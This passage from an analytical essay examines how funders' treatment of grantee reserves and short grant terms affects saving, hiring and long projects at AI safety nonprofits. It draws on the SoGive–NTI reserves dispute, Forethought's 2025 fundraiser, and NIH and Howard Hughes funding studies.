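However, the shares that funders deduct add up. If two funders each deduct the full $600,000 without checking what the other has done, the organization loses $1.2 million in grants, twice what it saved.

A funder may directly take back what a grantee saves on a restricted grant. Coefficient Giving requires grantees to return any money left when the grant or the project ends, unless it agrees to an extension. Money counts as spent once the grantee has signed a contract or issued a purchase order for it. A grantee that finishes a project under budget therefore has a reason to spend the rest before the end date. Coefficient also typically limits indirect costs to 15 percent of direct costs, or 10 percent at universities, so a project grant leaves little room for saving. The rule on returning money doesn't cover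 general support, which is one more reason grantees prefer it.

### Funders that let grantees save

A funder can restore the incentive to save by promising to ignore reserves up to a stated level. If the funder in the example ignored the first three months of reserves, the second organization would receive the full $2.4 million and start year 2 with $3 million. It could spend its whole budget every year and still have $600,000 left. This would cost the funder $600,000 once. Above three months, each dollar saved would again reduce the next grant, so most grantees would probably save up to the limit and stop.

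The funder has to announce the limit in advance. Otherwise, a director who expects the funder to deduct her savings from the next grant will already have spent them by renewal.

Funders can also pay into reserves directly. In early 2019, about five years before the Kendeda Fund was due to close, its adviser Diane Ives began planning how to leave grantees in good shape. She wanted each to have an operating reserve of at least three months' expenses, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Kendeda planned to let grantees choose how to build it. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Nonprofits Often Live on the Fiscal Brink* lists these reserve grants among the extras that Kendeda gave near its closing.

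A foundation that is about to close is well placed to build up a grantee's reserves, because it has no later grants to reduce. But the grantee's other funders can still reduce theirs. If Kendeda's grantees had lost that much from their other funders, the reserves would have disappeared within a year or two, and Kendeda would in effect have given the money to those funders. A foundation that wants to build up a grantee's reserves should therefore get the grantee's main funders to agree not to cut their grants in response.

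### Whether donors give less to richer charities

Individual donors seem to tolerate modest savings. *Do Donors Penalize Nonprofit Organizations with Accumulated Wealth?* (Calabrese, 2011) found that contributions fell when a nonprofit's wealth became excessive, and advised managers worried about losing donations to build only modest reserves. If donors respond this way, a nonprofit can save its first few months of reserves with fairly little risk to its funding, which it can't do under a strict top-up.

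Gifts may have fallen partly because charities with large reserves ask for less. The result is also a poor guide to AI safety groups, most of which depend on foundations and other large funders. Professional grantmakers usually see a grantee's budget and can subtract its savings from the grant, whereas small donors rarely read a balance sheet.

Later research suggests that the penalty arises partly because people who see signs that a charity has plenty of capacity tend to infer that it needs their money less, even though a capable charity may do more good with it. Donors also seem less forgiving of high executive pay when a charity has savings. In 44,807 observations from US tax filings, donations fell where the chief executive's pay was high relative to the organization's spending, and they fell further where the organization held excess cash.

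Some evidence suggests that donors don't always penalize reserves. MacKenzie Scott's grantees attracted new donations while much of her money was still unspent, perhaps because other donors took her choice as a recommendation. Ogura and Yi also found larger savings at nonprofits that rely on public support, which would be surprising if donors heavily penalized all saving.

### Limits set by law and by charity evaluators

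US law does little to stop a charity from saving. Private foundations have to pay out about 5 percent of their assets a year, but this rule doesn't apply to public charities, which include most nonprofits that raise money from many sources. State law often limits how much a charity may spend from an endowment each year. Pressure to hold smaller reserves comes mainly from donors and the evaluators who advise them.

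GiveWell (2011), which recommends charities to donors, limits its own reserves to what it needs to have 12 months of expenses covered by unrestricted assets at every point in the coming year. In its example, an organization that spends $30,000 a month and expects no income needs $720,000 now, so that it will still have $360,000 after a year. If it expects $500,000 in month six, it needs only $510,000, because its balance will fall to $360,000 in month five and then recover. When GiveWell has more than it needs, its board votes to set the excess aside irrevocably for grants to other organizations.

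This rule addresses donors' main worry, that their gifts will sit in the bank, by using money above the limit to fund another charity's work. An AI safety group could make the same promise, but its donors would then also have to trust it as a grantmaker.

SoGive (2021), another charity evaluator, normally rates a charity "too rich" if its reserves could fund all its activities for 18 months if all other funding stopped. SoGive makes exceptions for planned activities, the charity's own reserves policy and unusual risks. The rating may be tentative if the reserves are slightly below 18 months or the charity's plans are unclear.

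Eighteen months is fairly generous by the reserve formula. SoGive also leaves out any money the charity has a plan for, even a non-binding one. It considered using each charity's own upper limit instead of eighteen months, but few charities set or publish one.

### The dispute over the Nuclear Threat Initiative

In 2023 SoGive applied this test to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. NTI had about $85 million in net assets at the end of 2021 and was spending about $20 million a year, so it had more than four years of spending by SoGive's estimate. These are the figures in millions of dollars from ProPublica's *Nuclear Threat Initiative Inc* page:

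| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end | Years of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 41.8 | 24.6 | 78.7 | 3.2 |
| 2020 | 14.9 | 23.1 | 94.6 | 4.1 |
| 2021 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 85.2 | 3.9 |
| 2022 | 14.1 | 19.5 | 79.2 | 4.1 |
| 2023 | 19.9 | 19.0 | 81.3 | 4.3 |
| 2024 | 19.6 | 26.1 | 76.4 | 2.9 |

Some of this money may be restricted. But NTI had told SoGive in writing that it aimed to hold three to five times its annual spending in case fundraising fell short. SoGive was about 90 percent confident that NTI's reserves were far above the threshold.

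SoGive gave several reasons for advising donors to give elsewhere. A gift to a charity with years of money in the bank probably won't lead to more work soon. Large reserves also suggest that other funders are keen to give, and they can be a sign of weak governance. In SoGive's experience, many charities set their reserve target to match the amount they already hold.

SoGive suspected NTI of doing this. On a call in May 2023, NTI's fundraising staff first said that it had reserves because it had budgeted conservatively. Warren Buffett, a major donor, had been willing to let it keep the leftover money. The staff also said that the risk of nuclear war was high and that funding for the field had fallen. SoGive agreed, but thought these were reasons to spend the $85 million. It asked for a forecast of how NTI might draw down its savings, and NTI declined.

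SoGive also hoped that if enough donors refused to give, NTI would have to spend its reserves or produce a plan for them, so SoGive asked donors to tell NTI how much they would have given and why they hadn't. A small donor acting alone has much less effect. SoGive was about 95 percent confident in its policy for donors who follow a rule they would want everyone to follow, but only about 65 percent confident in its advice on NTI for donors who judge a gift by its consequences. It conceded that NTI wasn't unusually popular with funders, and that a large restricted grant would probably still pay for extra work.

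The Nuclear Threat Initiative replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that the problems it works on are "both urgent and multi-generational". It argued that organizations with long-term goals must work over multiple years, which requires strong finances, and that healthy balance sheets may help them sustain that work. It also said that SoGive's draft had too many errors to correct line by line, though some readers wanted it to correct at least the important ones.

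NTI's argument supports a substantial reserve but doesn't explain why it should be four years of spending and not two. A threat that lasts for generations will outlast either reserve, so NTI will have to keep raising money however much it has saved. A commenter made a better argument, pointing out that the MacArthur Foundation had stopped funding work on nuclear risk. Lost income would therefore take longer to replace, which could justify a larger reserve. SoGive replied that it would gladly have accepted such a reason if NTI had seemed to be managing its reserves with that in mind.

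NTI also told SoGive that it had recently spent more than it raised, and its tax filings confirm this. From 2020 to 2024, NTI's expenses exceeded its reported revenue by about $28 million in total, but its net assets fell by only about $2 million over the same period. Investment gains that don't count as revenue on the tax form probably made up most of the difference. The ratio in the table fell to 2.9 years in 2024, mainly because spending jumped by $7 million. This ratio is just under NTI's own minimum but almost twice SoGive's threshold.

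### Objections to the 18-month test

The exemption for planned money seems easy to exploit. One commenter pointed out that a charity could pass by writing a non-binding four-year plan and designating most of its reserves for it. SoGive answered that this hadn't been a problem so far and that it would respond if it became one. The loophole may do some good, because a written plan gives donors something to check. But two charities with the same cash and the same intentions could get different ratings because only one of them had written a plan.

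Another commenter asked whether charities hold small reserves because funders push them to, in which case the norm isn't evidence of what they need. SoGive had based its threshold partly on that norm, having looked at hundreds of charities, probably thousands, and found that policies of three or six months were common and anything over a year was extreme. The top-up example supports the objection. If grantees gain nothing by saving, most will save little, and an evaluator who surveys them will conclude that three months is normal. SoGive also thinks charities often base their targets on the reserves they already have, which makes the survey even weaker evidence of need. The 18-month threshold may be reasonable, but it has to be justified by how long charities take to replace lost income.

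A charity also spends its savings eventually. One commenter imagined an organization that spends a quarter of its reserves each year and earns 5 percent on the rest. A $1 gift then adds 25 cents to its spending in the first year, about 20 cents in the second and 16 cents in the third. The total eventually reaches about $1.18 because the unspent money earns interest. On this view, reserves only delay the spending of a gift, which matters if work done now is worth more than work done later.

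The calculation assumes that the organization draws on its reserves. NTI had described its reserves as a backup that it didn't expect to need. If a charity keeps its reserves at a fixed level, a gift to them may go unspent until fundraising fails.

A charity that already has its reserve and isn't growing can spend everything it receives. A critic of large reserves on the same forum went too far in the other direction by arguing that, under a policy of three to five years' reserves, every dollar spent in a year leaves another three to five dollars in the bank. That is true when spending grows. If NTI wants to increase its annual spending by $1 million and keep four years of reserves, it must raise $4 million once in addition to the extra $1 million a year. A donor therefore needs to know whether the next gift would pay for work or add to the reserve, and can't tell from the size of the reserve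 alone.

### The same argument over AI safety groups

Donors had this argument about AI safety groups several years earlier. The 2018 edition of an annual review of AI safety charities, written to help donors choose between them, gave less weight to a charity's request for money if the charity wanted more than a year of runway. Its author thought a year should be plenty of time to raise more. Money held in reserve could instead pay for current work, and future donors could pay for future work. The author also worried that a group with large reserves might pursue its own priorities because it would no longer have to convince donors of its value.

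The author then considered what happens if a charity insists on more runway than its donors will pay for. Suppose donors fill a charity's account to 12 months of its current budget, but the charity wants 18 months and gets there by cutting its budget by a third. The next year, donors fill the account to 12 months of the smaller budget, and the charity cuts again. A budget of $2.4 million falls to $1.6 million, then $1.07 million, and is about $320,000 after five cuts. The author didn't regard this as a flaw, since the money would go to groups that turn donations into research sooner.

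The charity would probably accept 12 months long before it had shrunk that far. The process also selects for willingness to take financial risks, which has little to do with the quality of the research. A group might want 18 months because its only large funder is slow to decide, and donors would gain nothing by replacing it with a bolder group with the same funder.

One reader replied that with 12 months of runway, a charity that raises money once a year comes close to bankruptcy every year. With 18 months, it would have at least six months to recover from a bad fundraising drive.

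The two were partly counting from different dates. Suppose a group spends $100,000 a month and raises all its money in December. If it has $1.2 million in January, just after its drive, it will have $100,000 left at the start of the next December, and one failed drive will close it. If it has $1.2 million at the start of December, before the drive, it can raise nothing and still last until the following December. The author had the second, safer case in mind, having asked charities for their runway in December, but conceded that this made other December donors responsible for a rescue and that 18 months might be a fairer limit. By 2021, the review discounted only requests for much more than about 18 months.

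By the review's 2019 estimates, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had 1.2 years of runway, MIRI had 1.4 and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI had 2.2. All three were over the 12-month limit, but only the Berkeley center was over the 18-month limit.

The review's 18-month limit is also stricter than SoGive's because the review divided all of a group's cash and pledges by its next annual budget, while SoGive leaves out any money with a plan attached. A group with enough money for one year of planned spending and another year's worth of unassigned savings has 24 months of reserves by the review's method and 12 by SoGive's. A donor following the review would hesitate to give to this group, but SoGive wouldn't consider its reserves too large.

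### What the main AI safety funders publish

Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy don't appear to publish any limit on grantees' reserves. They also don't appear to publish any promise to ignore reserves, so reserves could still affect their decisions.

During an investigation, Coefficient Giving asks applicants how much they want and how they would use grants of different sizes. An organization with large savings may find it hard to explain what a bigger grant would add. Coefficient refers grantees to an outside guide on cash management, which it describes as general suggestions.

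Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* page lists the questions its staff ask before recommending a grant to the donors they advise, including what would happen if Longview didn't recommend the funding. If an organization has 18 months of expenses in reserve, the project might go ahead anyway, at least for a while. Longview's staff could then recommend less, even without a rule about reserves. They could also decide that the organization would be taking a serious risk by spending its savings, and recommend the full amount.

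Applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund are even less able to predict how their savings will be judged, because the fund's evaluators change every round and may view savings differently. The fund's matching pledges don't protect what a grantee has already saved, but they do reward it for finding other donors. A grantee that raises $100,000 elsewhere gets $100,000 less from a funder that tops it up, but $200,000 more under a two-to-one pledge, up to the pledge's limit. The fund says the program is partly meant to make grantees more independent and better able to raise money.

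Grantees need reserves of different sizes, so funders may prefer to judge each case rather than publish a policy. But a funder can publish a default and still make exceptions, as SoGive does. For example, a funder might say that it normally ignores the first six months of unrestricted reserves and will ask about anything above that. Until funders do this, a director who may delay two hires to build a reserve should first ask her main funder whether it would deduct the money from her next grant.

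## How short runway affects hiring

If the director goes ahead with her hires, her runway gets shorter, because every new salary adds to the monthly burn. Suppose an organization has $2.4 million of unrestricted money and spends $200,000 a month, so it can last 12 months. It then hires three researchers, who cost $15,000 a month each including taxes and benefits. Its burn rises to $245,000 and its runway falls to 9.8 months:

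*runway after hiring = cash ÷ (old burn + monthly cost of the hires)*

If no new money arrives, the organization has $930,000 left after six months, enough for another 3.8 months. Without the hires it would have had $1.2 million, enough for six months. The hires shorten the runway by 2.2 months, which is less than a fifth of the runway at the start but more than a third of what would have remained six months later.

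The same salary shortens a smaller group's runway more. A three-person group that spends $45,000 a month and has $540,000 can last 12 months. If it hires a fourth person at $15,000 a month, it can last nine.

Recruiting takes time too. If the three researchers start four months after the organization decides to hire, it will have $1.6 million on their first day, enough for 6.5 months. If a renewal takes six months to arrange, the director has about two weeks from then to apply for one, and the new staff will have done almost nothing that she can cite.

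### Waiting, fixed terms and ready-made researchers

A cautious director may wait to hire until the funder has decided on the renewal. Suppose the funder decides after six months not to renew. The next table shows how long the organization could then keep paying its original team, depending on what it did about the three researchers.

| Choice | Cash after six months ($ million) | Months left for the original team |
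|---|---|---|
| Hires nobody | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| Hires three people on six-month contracts | 0.93 | 4.7 |
| Hires three permanent staff, then dismisses them with two months' pay | 0.93 | 4.2 |
| Hires three permanent staff and keeps them | 0.93 | 3.8 |

If closing properly takes two months, as in the first worked example, the organization that hired nobody has four months to look for another funder. The one that hired three people and kept them has 1.8 months, and few funders decide that quickly.

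However, waiting means losing 18 months of researchers' work (three people for six months) whether or not the funder renews. If the chance of renewal is 80 percent, the organization loses this work every time but needs the longer search only one time in five. The best candidates may also take other jobs in the meantime. An organization with good prospects of renewal and some savings should probably hire, and one that expects a refusal should probably wait.

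In this example, a fixed-term contract saves the employer little. The six-month contracts leave the original team only about two weeks more runway than permanent jobs with two months' notice. Most of the cost is the $270,000 that the organization has already paid the new staff, which is the same under either contract. Staff on fixed terms also have to start looking for their next jobs almost as soon as they arrive. Fixed terms make more sense where dismissal is slow or expensive, or where the work itself is temporary.

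Short runway also makes training hard to justify. If a researcher starts when her employer has 6.5 months of money left, and she needs six months to become useful, it can count on only two weeks of useful work from her. Someone who needs one month would provide 5.5 months, eleven times as much. With three years of money, the figures would be 30 and 35 months, and the employer could choose the more promising person.

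This could exclude a lot of people. The founder of one AI safety organization guessed in 2023 that the field had about twice as many candidates as places, counting only people who could contribute within a month, and about 20 times as many if employers could wait up to half a year and offer decent mentoring. These numbers came from the founder's impressions of hiring rounds and training programs, so the tenfold difference is very rough. Money is only part of the explanation. Hiring managers in 2026 still wanted researchers who could work without much supervision, largely because there were too few senior people to supervise the others. A longer grant might make it easier to recruit a mentor, but it wouldn't provide one by itself.

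Short runway is most likely to put off senior people. In the argument over large reserves, one commenter pointed out that someone in their twenties might happily join an organization with little money in the bank, but someone in mid-career with a family might not if they had to move to another city. Someone replied that a charity could attract such a person more easily by designating money for their salary for, say, the next three years.

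That would help, but it moves some of the risk onto colleagues. Three years of pay for one of the researchers in the example comes to $540,000. Setting it aside leaves $1.86 million for everyone else, which lasts 9.3 months instead of 12. The board can also vote to release designated funds, which weakens the promise. A candidate who is about to sell a house should ask for a long notice period or severance pay in the contract.

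### Forethought's 2025 hiring round

Forethought, a nonprofit based in Oxford, researches how society could handle a transition to superintelligent AI. In late 2025 it was choosing new researchers and raising money at the same time. According to its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), Forethought had enough money to last until mid-December 2026 on its baseline budget. It wanted $2.4 million to continue on that budget until June 2027, or $3.9 million to expand as well.

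| | Baseline | Expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Budget for 2026 | $4.1 million | $5.1 million |
| Full-time equivalent staff | 12.9 | 16.0 |
| Money sought to reach June 2027 | $2.4 million | $3.9 million |

The three extra posts added $1 million to the 2026 budget. That is more than $300,000 each, well above a typical salary there, because the expansion budget also covers program costs and overhead. The remaining $0.5 million difference between the two requests would pay for the larger organization in the first half of 2027.

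Forethought could have hired the extra people without raising more money, but this would have shortened its runway. It had about $3.9 million at the start of 2026, assuming it was spending the baseline budget evenly. That would have lasted until mid-December on the baseline budget, or early October on the expansion budget.

Forethought had a strong pool of candidates and expected to hire at least three researchers, with the final number depending partly on money. Its director, Max Dalton, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that Forethought might soon want to make offers or grants to more people than it could fund.

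Two large funders, Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving, had evaluated Forethought and were recommending it to donors. But Dalton said that Coefficient had recently checked with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and learned that Forethought didn't fit the foundation's preferences at the time. Forethought therefore relied mainly on private donors who were sympathetic to its unusual research, and they weren't giving enough to close its funding gap easily. A candidate who had heard only about the endorsements could have thought the job was much more secure than it was.

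Forethought reported in its Manifund appeal, *Research on how to navigate the transition*, that it had raised $5.2 million in the previous 12 months. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who gives away other donors' money through the platform, decided to support it. He noted that Forethought wanted 18 months of runway while growing aggressively. He thought it already had enough money that his grant wasn't critical, but that the grant would make it a little more comfortable growing so fast. This seems the right way to think about such a grant, since its main effect may be on how many job offers a director is willing to make while the organization still has months of funding left.

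Job postings show some of the adaptations described above, though lack of money may not be the reason. Forethought's *(Senior) Research Fellow* (2025) advertises for senior researchers who can make progress without much guidance, and for less experienced people to work alongside them. It also offers visits of 3 to 12 months for people who want a short stay, such as academics on sabbatical.

Forethought had 15 staff by the summer of 2026, according to its advertisement for a second operations person, *Operations Associate / Manager* (2026). Its *About us* page listed 14 team members later that year. Both figures fall between the staff numbers in the two budgets, although some staff may work part-time. A partly successful appeal would explain this, but so would a few candidates turning down offers.

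The operations job was permanent, and Forethought planned to make offers in early October, ten weeks before its original money was due to run out, though it had presumably raised more by then. Candidates could instead choose an 18-month "tour of duty", in which they commit to a fixed period but can stay on afterwards. This gives the employee, rather than the employer, the option to end the relationship, which makes it much more attractive than an ordinary fixed-term contract to someone worried about security.

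### Other groups that waited or grew

Palisade Research, a Berkeley nonprofit, studies catastrophic risks from AI and explains them to policymakers and the public. Its *Help us research catastrophic AI risks and tell the world* (2025) reported about seven months of runway in December 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had promised to match donations up to $1,133,000, so Palisade would have received nearly $2.3 million if donors had given enough to use the full match. Palisade said the money would help it operate through 2026 and let it hire two to four research engineers and two or three people for science communication.

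Palisade therefore needed the same appeal to pay for its existing staff and four to seven new hires. Unless the appeal did well, an engineer who accepted a job in December and started in March would have joined an organization with about four months of money left. The new salaries would have shortened that.

In the same month, MIRI didn't know whether it would add one or two people to its communications team or many more, and gave its budget as part of the reason. It became more confident about hiring after its reserves grew. This kind of uncertainty is difficult partly because a team of two and a team of ten need different managers and plans, so a director who starts small and adds people later has to redo some of the work.

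The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review and Fundraiser 2025* (2025) lists plans to hire one to three empirical researchers, a researcher on when and how to intervene, and a community coordinator. Each hire also raises the amount the center needs for its 12-month reserve, so the $400,000 it requested would cover only one researcher and part of another at the cost assumed earlier. Money for the other hires would have to come from elsewhere in the budget. The center also cut back its community work in 2025 after several staff left, but it doesn't attribute the departures to funding, so more runway might not have kept those people.

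Some funded groups have grown very quickly. Kairos, which runs training programs and supports university groups for people entering AI safety, had three staff in January 2026. When Kairos (2026) announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years, it had 12 staff, was recruiting for ten roles, and aimed to reach 18 staff by the end of the year.

The grant can't be the whole cause, since Kairos had already decided in February to expand. Its reasons included more money in the field, more confidence in its ability to run ambitious projects and a shortage of people with general organizational skills. Salaries account for a small part of the grant. Even if each of 18 employees cost $300,000 a year, payroll would take $5.4 million of the $25 million in annual funding. Much of the rest will presumably go to programs and new organizations. With its payroll covered several times over for two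 years, Kairos can hire without worrying that any one employee will shorten its runway much.

A reader of the announcement warned Kairos about growing too fast and advised it to be ready to fire people afterwards. Sudden funding does create this risk, because a director with $50 million doesn't have to think as hard about each hire as one with seven months of runway.

FAR.AI planned to expand its research team from 15 people to at least 30 within a year of securing its 2025 funding commitments. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* also says the money will help FAR.AI attract researchers with competitive pay and long-term positions. FAR.AI's largest grant runs for three years, so it can make that offer more credibly than a group on annual grants.

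According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy (2026), many US nonprofits outside AI safety entered 2025 expecting to keep hiring. After the federal government paused or took back grants, some froze hiring, and others cut staff or whole programs.

For AI safety groups in 2026, a shortage of grantmakers may be a bigger obstacle than a lack of money. Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says that dozens of philanthropists hope to give tens of billions of dollars over the next several years. It estimates that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, funding dozens or hundreds of full-time workers. These claims come from a recruitment post, so they may be optimistic. But if they are roughly right, some groups are holding back job offers because their grant applications are awaiting review, and a quick provisional answer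 would help them as much as a larger grant.

### Is security cheaper than pay?

The post that began the debate on longer grants argued that AI safety and related fields offered good salaries and offices but poor job security. People value security more as they get older, especially if they have children. Grantmakers may overlook this because their own jobs tend to be stable. The post suggested offering stable income could often be cheaper than raising pay.

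Suppose a researcher earns $150,000 on a one-year grant with an 80 percent chance of renewal, and would need four months to find another job. She has a 20 percent chance of losing $50,000, so her expected loss is $10,000 a year. A $10,000 raise would compensate her on average. The funder could instead promise four months' pay if it doesn't renew, which would also cost $10,000 on average.

The promise is the better deal if she is cautious, for example because she has a mortgage. Four months without pay could hurt her far more than a series of small raises would help, so she might want a raise of $20,000 or $30,000 to accept the risk. The promise is better still if she underestimates her chances of being renewed. If the funder knows she has a 99 percent chance, the promise costs it an average of only $500, but she would still want at least $10,000 in extra pay because she believes the risk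 is 20 percent. The case for the promise is weakest for a young researcher with savings and several job offers, who would rather have the money.

One former grantee in the debate said that job insecurity was a huge reason for leaving grant-funded work, and had often heard the same complaint from others. This evidence is anecdotal, and people who stayed because they liked the freedom had less reason to comment, but the debate also missed people who never applied because of the insecurity.

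The main critic thought job security has drawbacks that are hard to see. The places with the most secure jobs, such as government, tenured academia and big technology companies, also seemed to him the least productive per person. He argued that competition lets newcomers replace weak performers. Another participant replied that research links job insecurity to lower productivity and worse health. Neither point settles much, because a government office differs from a start-up in many ways besides job security, and evidence that fear of dismissal does harm doesn't show what would happen if nobody could be dismissed.

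The critic also pointed out that most American companies can dismiss people for almost any reason, and thought this helped workers move to where they were most useful. The best answer was that such a job still differs from a one-year contract that ends unless the worker reapplies. An employee with two weeks' notice has 50 fewer weeks of legal security than someone starting that contract. Yet many people prefer the ordinary job because they expect it to continue, are more likely to still have an income in a few years, and don't have to reapply to keep it. Most employees would be angry if their employer asked them to reapply for their own job, because it would suggest that the employer wanted them gone.

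The critic largely accepted this. He wanted funders to be free to support the best people next year, and he didn't want insecurity for its own sake.

A long grant to an organization also doesn't give its staff tenure. A director with three years of money can still dismiss someone who does poor work, and may find it easier because she has time to recruit a replacement. The critic's worry applies more directly to grants that pay an individual, where only the funder could end the arrangement. It applies to organizations mainly if the director is the weak performer.

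One participant suggested aiming for the Danish model, often called flexicurity, in which employers can dismiss people fairly easily but the state supports them well while they look for work. A charity could give staff much of the same protection by promising several months of severance pay, and the director could still change the team. She would have to add the severance to her wind-down reserve.

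### What happened when laboratories lost funding for a while

The best measurements of how a funding gap affects staff come from American biomedical laboratories. Many of these labs depend on an NIH grant called the R01, which usually lasts four or five years, after which the lead scientist can apply to renew it. Sometimes the renewal arrives late, perhaps because Congress hasn't passed a budget.

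*Science, interrupted* (Tham, 2023) used spending records from 31 universities to compare laboratories whose grant renewals came more than 30 days late with laboratories whose renewals came on time. All of the renewals came within the same fiscal year, so the study measures the damage from a delay and the uncertainty around it, not from losing a grant.

Among laboratories with a single R01, those renewed late spent 52 percent less than those renewed on time over the 16 months from three months before the old grant expired to a year after. In the worst month they spent 96 percent less. Payments to staff fell by more than 90 percent at their lowest point, and total spending took about nine months after expiry to catch up. Part of the early gap may be because laboratories that knew they would be renewed began spending the new money in advance.

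Laboratories with more than one R01 grant kept their total spending steady but paid somewhat fewer people. Tham suggests that scientists hesitate to make long commitments to staff until they know whether the money is coming. David Cheresh, a cancer researcher with a strong funding record, said that the NIH's uncertainty "reflects itself in my willingness to hire."

A fall in grant payments doesn't prove that people lost their jobs. A graduate student might teach for a term, and a university might pay some salaries from its own funds, which Tham couldn't see. To find out where people went, Tham, Staudt and colleagues linked university records to tax and earnings data in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024). They again used difference-in-differences, the method Walsh applied to MacKenzie Scott's gifts.

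In laboratories with a single R01, a funding gap of more than 30 days made workers 3 percentage points more likely to no longer have a job in the US. This was a 40 percent increase, which implies a rise from about 7.5 percent to 10.5 percent. About half of the extra people without US jobs appeared to have left the country permanently. Those who kept working in the US earned about 20 percent less than people whose laboratories had continuous funding. Tham and colleagues found no such harm in laboratories with several grants, and professors, who usually have long contracts, were largely protected.

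These laboratories had about eight people each, so an extra 3 percent means roughly one more person without a US job for every four interrupted laboratories. This understates how many staff the laboratories lost when staff payments fell by 90 percent, because it excludes people who moved to another American employer. It also comes from laboratories whose delayed funding eventually arrived.

The NIH doesn't choose at random which renewals to delay, and it may have put its favorite projects first. If so, some of the difference could be because the interrupted laboratories were weaker. This is less worrying because Tham found no sign that the interrupted scientists had been publishing less beforehand. The estimates of how the gaps affected later publications were too imprecise to show whether research output suffered.

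Like one of these laboratories, a small AI safety nonprofit has a handful of specialized staff, one person who raises most of the money, and often one main funder. Its position is worse in some respects. Nobody pays its director a professor's salary during a funding gap, and it has no university to support it, though even a university may not help much with wages. An administrator told Tham that internal money was harder to get for staff than for other costs. A nonprofit on one- or two-year grants also has to renew its funding far more often than a laboratory with a four- or five-year R01.

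Laboratory workers also differ from AI safety researchers. Many are graduate students and postdoctoral researchers who expect to move on within a few years, so a funding gap may only make them leave sooner. An AI safety researcher who loses a job may quickly find another at an AI company. She would barely show up in unemployment statistics, but the nonprofit would still have lost her, and she might no longer work on safety. The 3-point figure is therefore a poor forecast for AI safety groups. The difference between laboratories with one grant and those with several is more likely to apply to these groups, because it depends only on having other money for wages.

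A nonprofit could use its reserve to pay staff while a grant is delayed. An organization with monthly costs of $200,000 could cover a two-month delay with $400,000 of unrestricted savings. A second grant could cover those salaries only if its terms allowed it.

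## How short runway affects long projects and strategy

A late grant interrupts work that has already begun. Organizations also avoid starting some projects because they would have nothing to show from them when they next have to ask for money. A group on a 12-month grant may have to apply for renewal after six months, when it can be hard to tell whether a two-year project is going well.

### Running out midway and never starting

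Take the three-person group from the hiring example, which spends $45,000 a month. It can spend the next two years on a series of short studies, or on one long project that is worth nothing until it is finished. If a year of short studies counts as 1, the long project has to be worth a certain amount before the group should choose it:

| Funding | Expected value of short studies | Chance of finishing the long project | Value the long project must exceed |
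|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year grant | 2 | 100% | 2 |
| Annual grants, 80% chance of renewal either way | 1.8 | 80% | 2.25 |
| Annual grants, 80% chance with published studies and 40% without | 1.8 | 40% | 4.5 |

The rise from 2 to 2.25 comes from the ordinary risk of running out of money midway. A group that is refused more funding loses out under either choice, but if it did short studies, it still has its first year's results.

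The jump to 4.5 happens because choosing the long project makes a refusal more likely. Even a patient funder may be unable to tell slow progress from failure after six months without results, whereas three published studies would give it something to judge. The group can anticipate this, so it may sensibly choose the short studies even if the long project would be worth four times as much as a year of them.

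The numbers are invented, and unfinished work is usually worth something. If half of the long project were worth as much as half a year of short studies, the last threshold would fall from 4.5 to 3.75.

A second funder willing to step in would deal with the risk of running out of money midway, but the group needs something else to make the long project a reasonable choice. It needs a longer grant, savings, or a funder that will judge it on something other than finished results. For example, an investigator who checks in every six months could read drafts and question the researchers, though grantmakers have little time for this.

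### Cutting the project up, paying for it or dropping it

The group could divide the project into steps that each produce something visible. If two months of extra work produced an interim result that raised the chance of renewal from 40 to 80 percent, the group would double its chance of finishing. Dividing the work is easy with a dataset, which the group can release in parts, but much harder with theoretical research, where the first year may go into finding out which question to ask.

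A larger organization can take on a slow project and still have results from quicker ones to show its funder. If two of its ten researchers spend two years on something difficult, it can report what the other eight have done. A group of three has less other work to report.

Savings are the most flexible answer, but they have to last past the end of the project. Suppose the funder refuses to renew after the first year. The group needs $540,000 to finish in month 24, and if it then takes six months to turn the results into a new grant, it needs another $270,000 to stay together, for a total of 18 months of reserves. The Center on Long-Term Risk aims for 12 months, which would cover the rest of such a project but not the six months after it.

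With enough savings, the group can finish whichever kind of work it chooses, so the long project again needs to be worth only a little more than 2. But the group would have to use its reserve 60 percent of the time if it chose the long project, compared with 20 percent if it did short studies. On average, it would spend $216,000 more of its savings to finish the second year.

Otherwise the group drops the idea. Few outsiders will know, because an organization has little reason to announce a project it never started, so it is hard to tell how often short runway stops long projects in AI safety. The evidence is better in science, where funders have given similar researchers very different terms.

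### The Howard Hughes investigators

The best-known comparison is between American biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private research charity, and similar biologists who relied on NIH grants (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, *Incentives and Creativity*, 2011).

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed its investigators for five years and usually renewed them at least once. It chose people rather than projects, so an investigator could drop an idea and try another without asking permission. It tolerated early failure, and investigators who lost their appointment received two more years of declining support. A typical NIH grant lasted three to five years and paid for a project described in advance, and the NIH was much less forgiving at renewal if that project had failed.

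The Howard Hughes Medical Institute picks exceptional scientists, so a simple comparison of the two groups would be misleading. Azoulay and colleagues therefore compared investigators appointed in the mid-1990s with winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the life sciences. They estimated each scientist's chance of being appointed from their record up to that point, and gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the investigators. They then used difference-in-differences to estimate how an appointment changed a scientist's output.

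The appointment increased the number of papers by an estimated 39 percent, and the number of papers in the most cited 1 percent by 96 percent. The investigators also published 35 percent more papers that were cited less than their least cited paper from before the appointment, after adjusting for the papers' age. They moved into new topics more often, too.

The increase in flops is some evidence against the objection that Howard Hughes simply spotted scientists who were about to do better anyway, because scientists who were just improving should have had fewer failures. But the investigators also published 39 percent more papers in total, so flops made up about the same share of their work as before, which weakens this evidence. The pattern fits a mixture of better work and bolder work, but it doesn't show how much of each there was.

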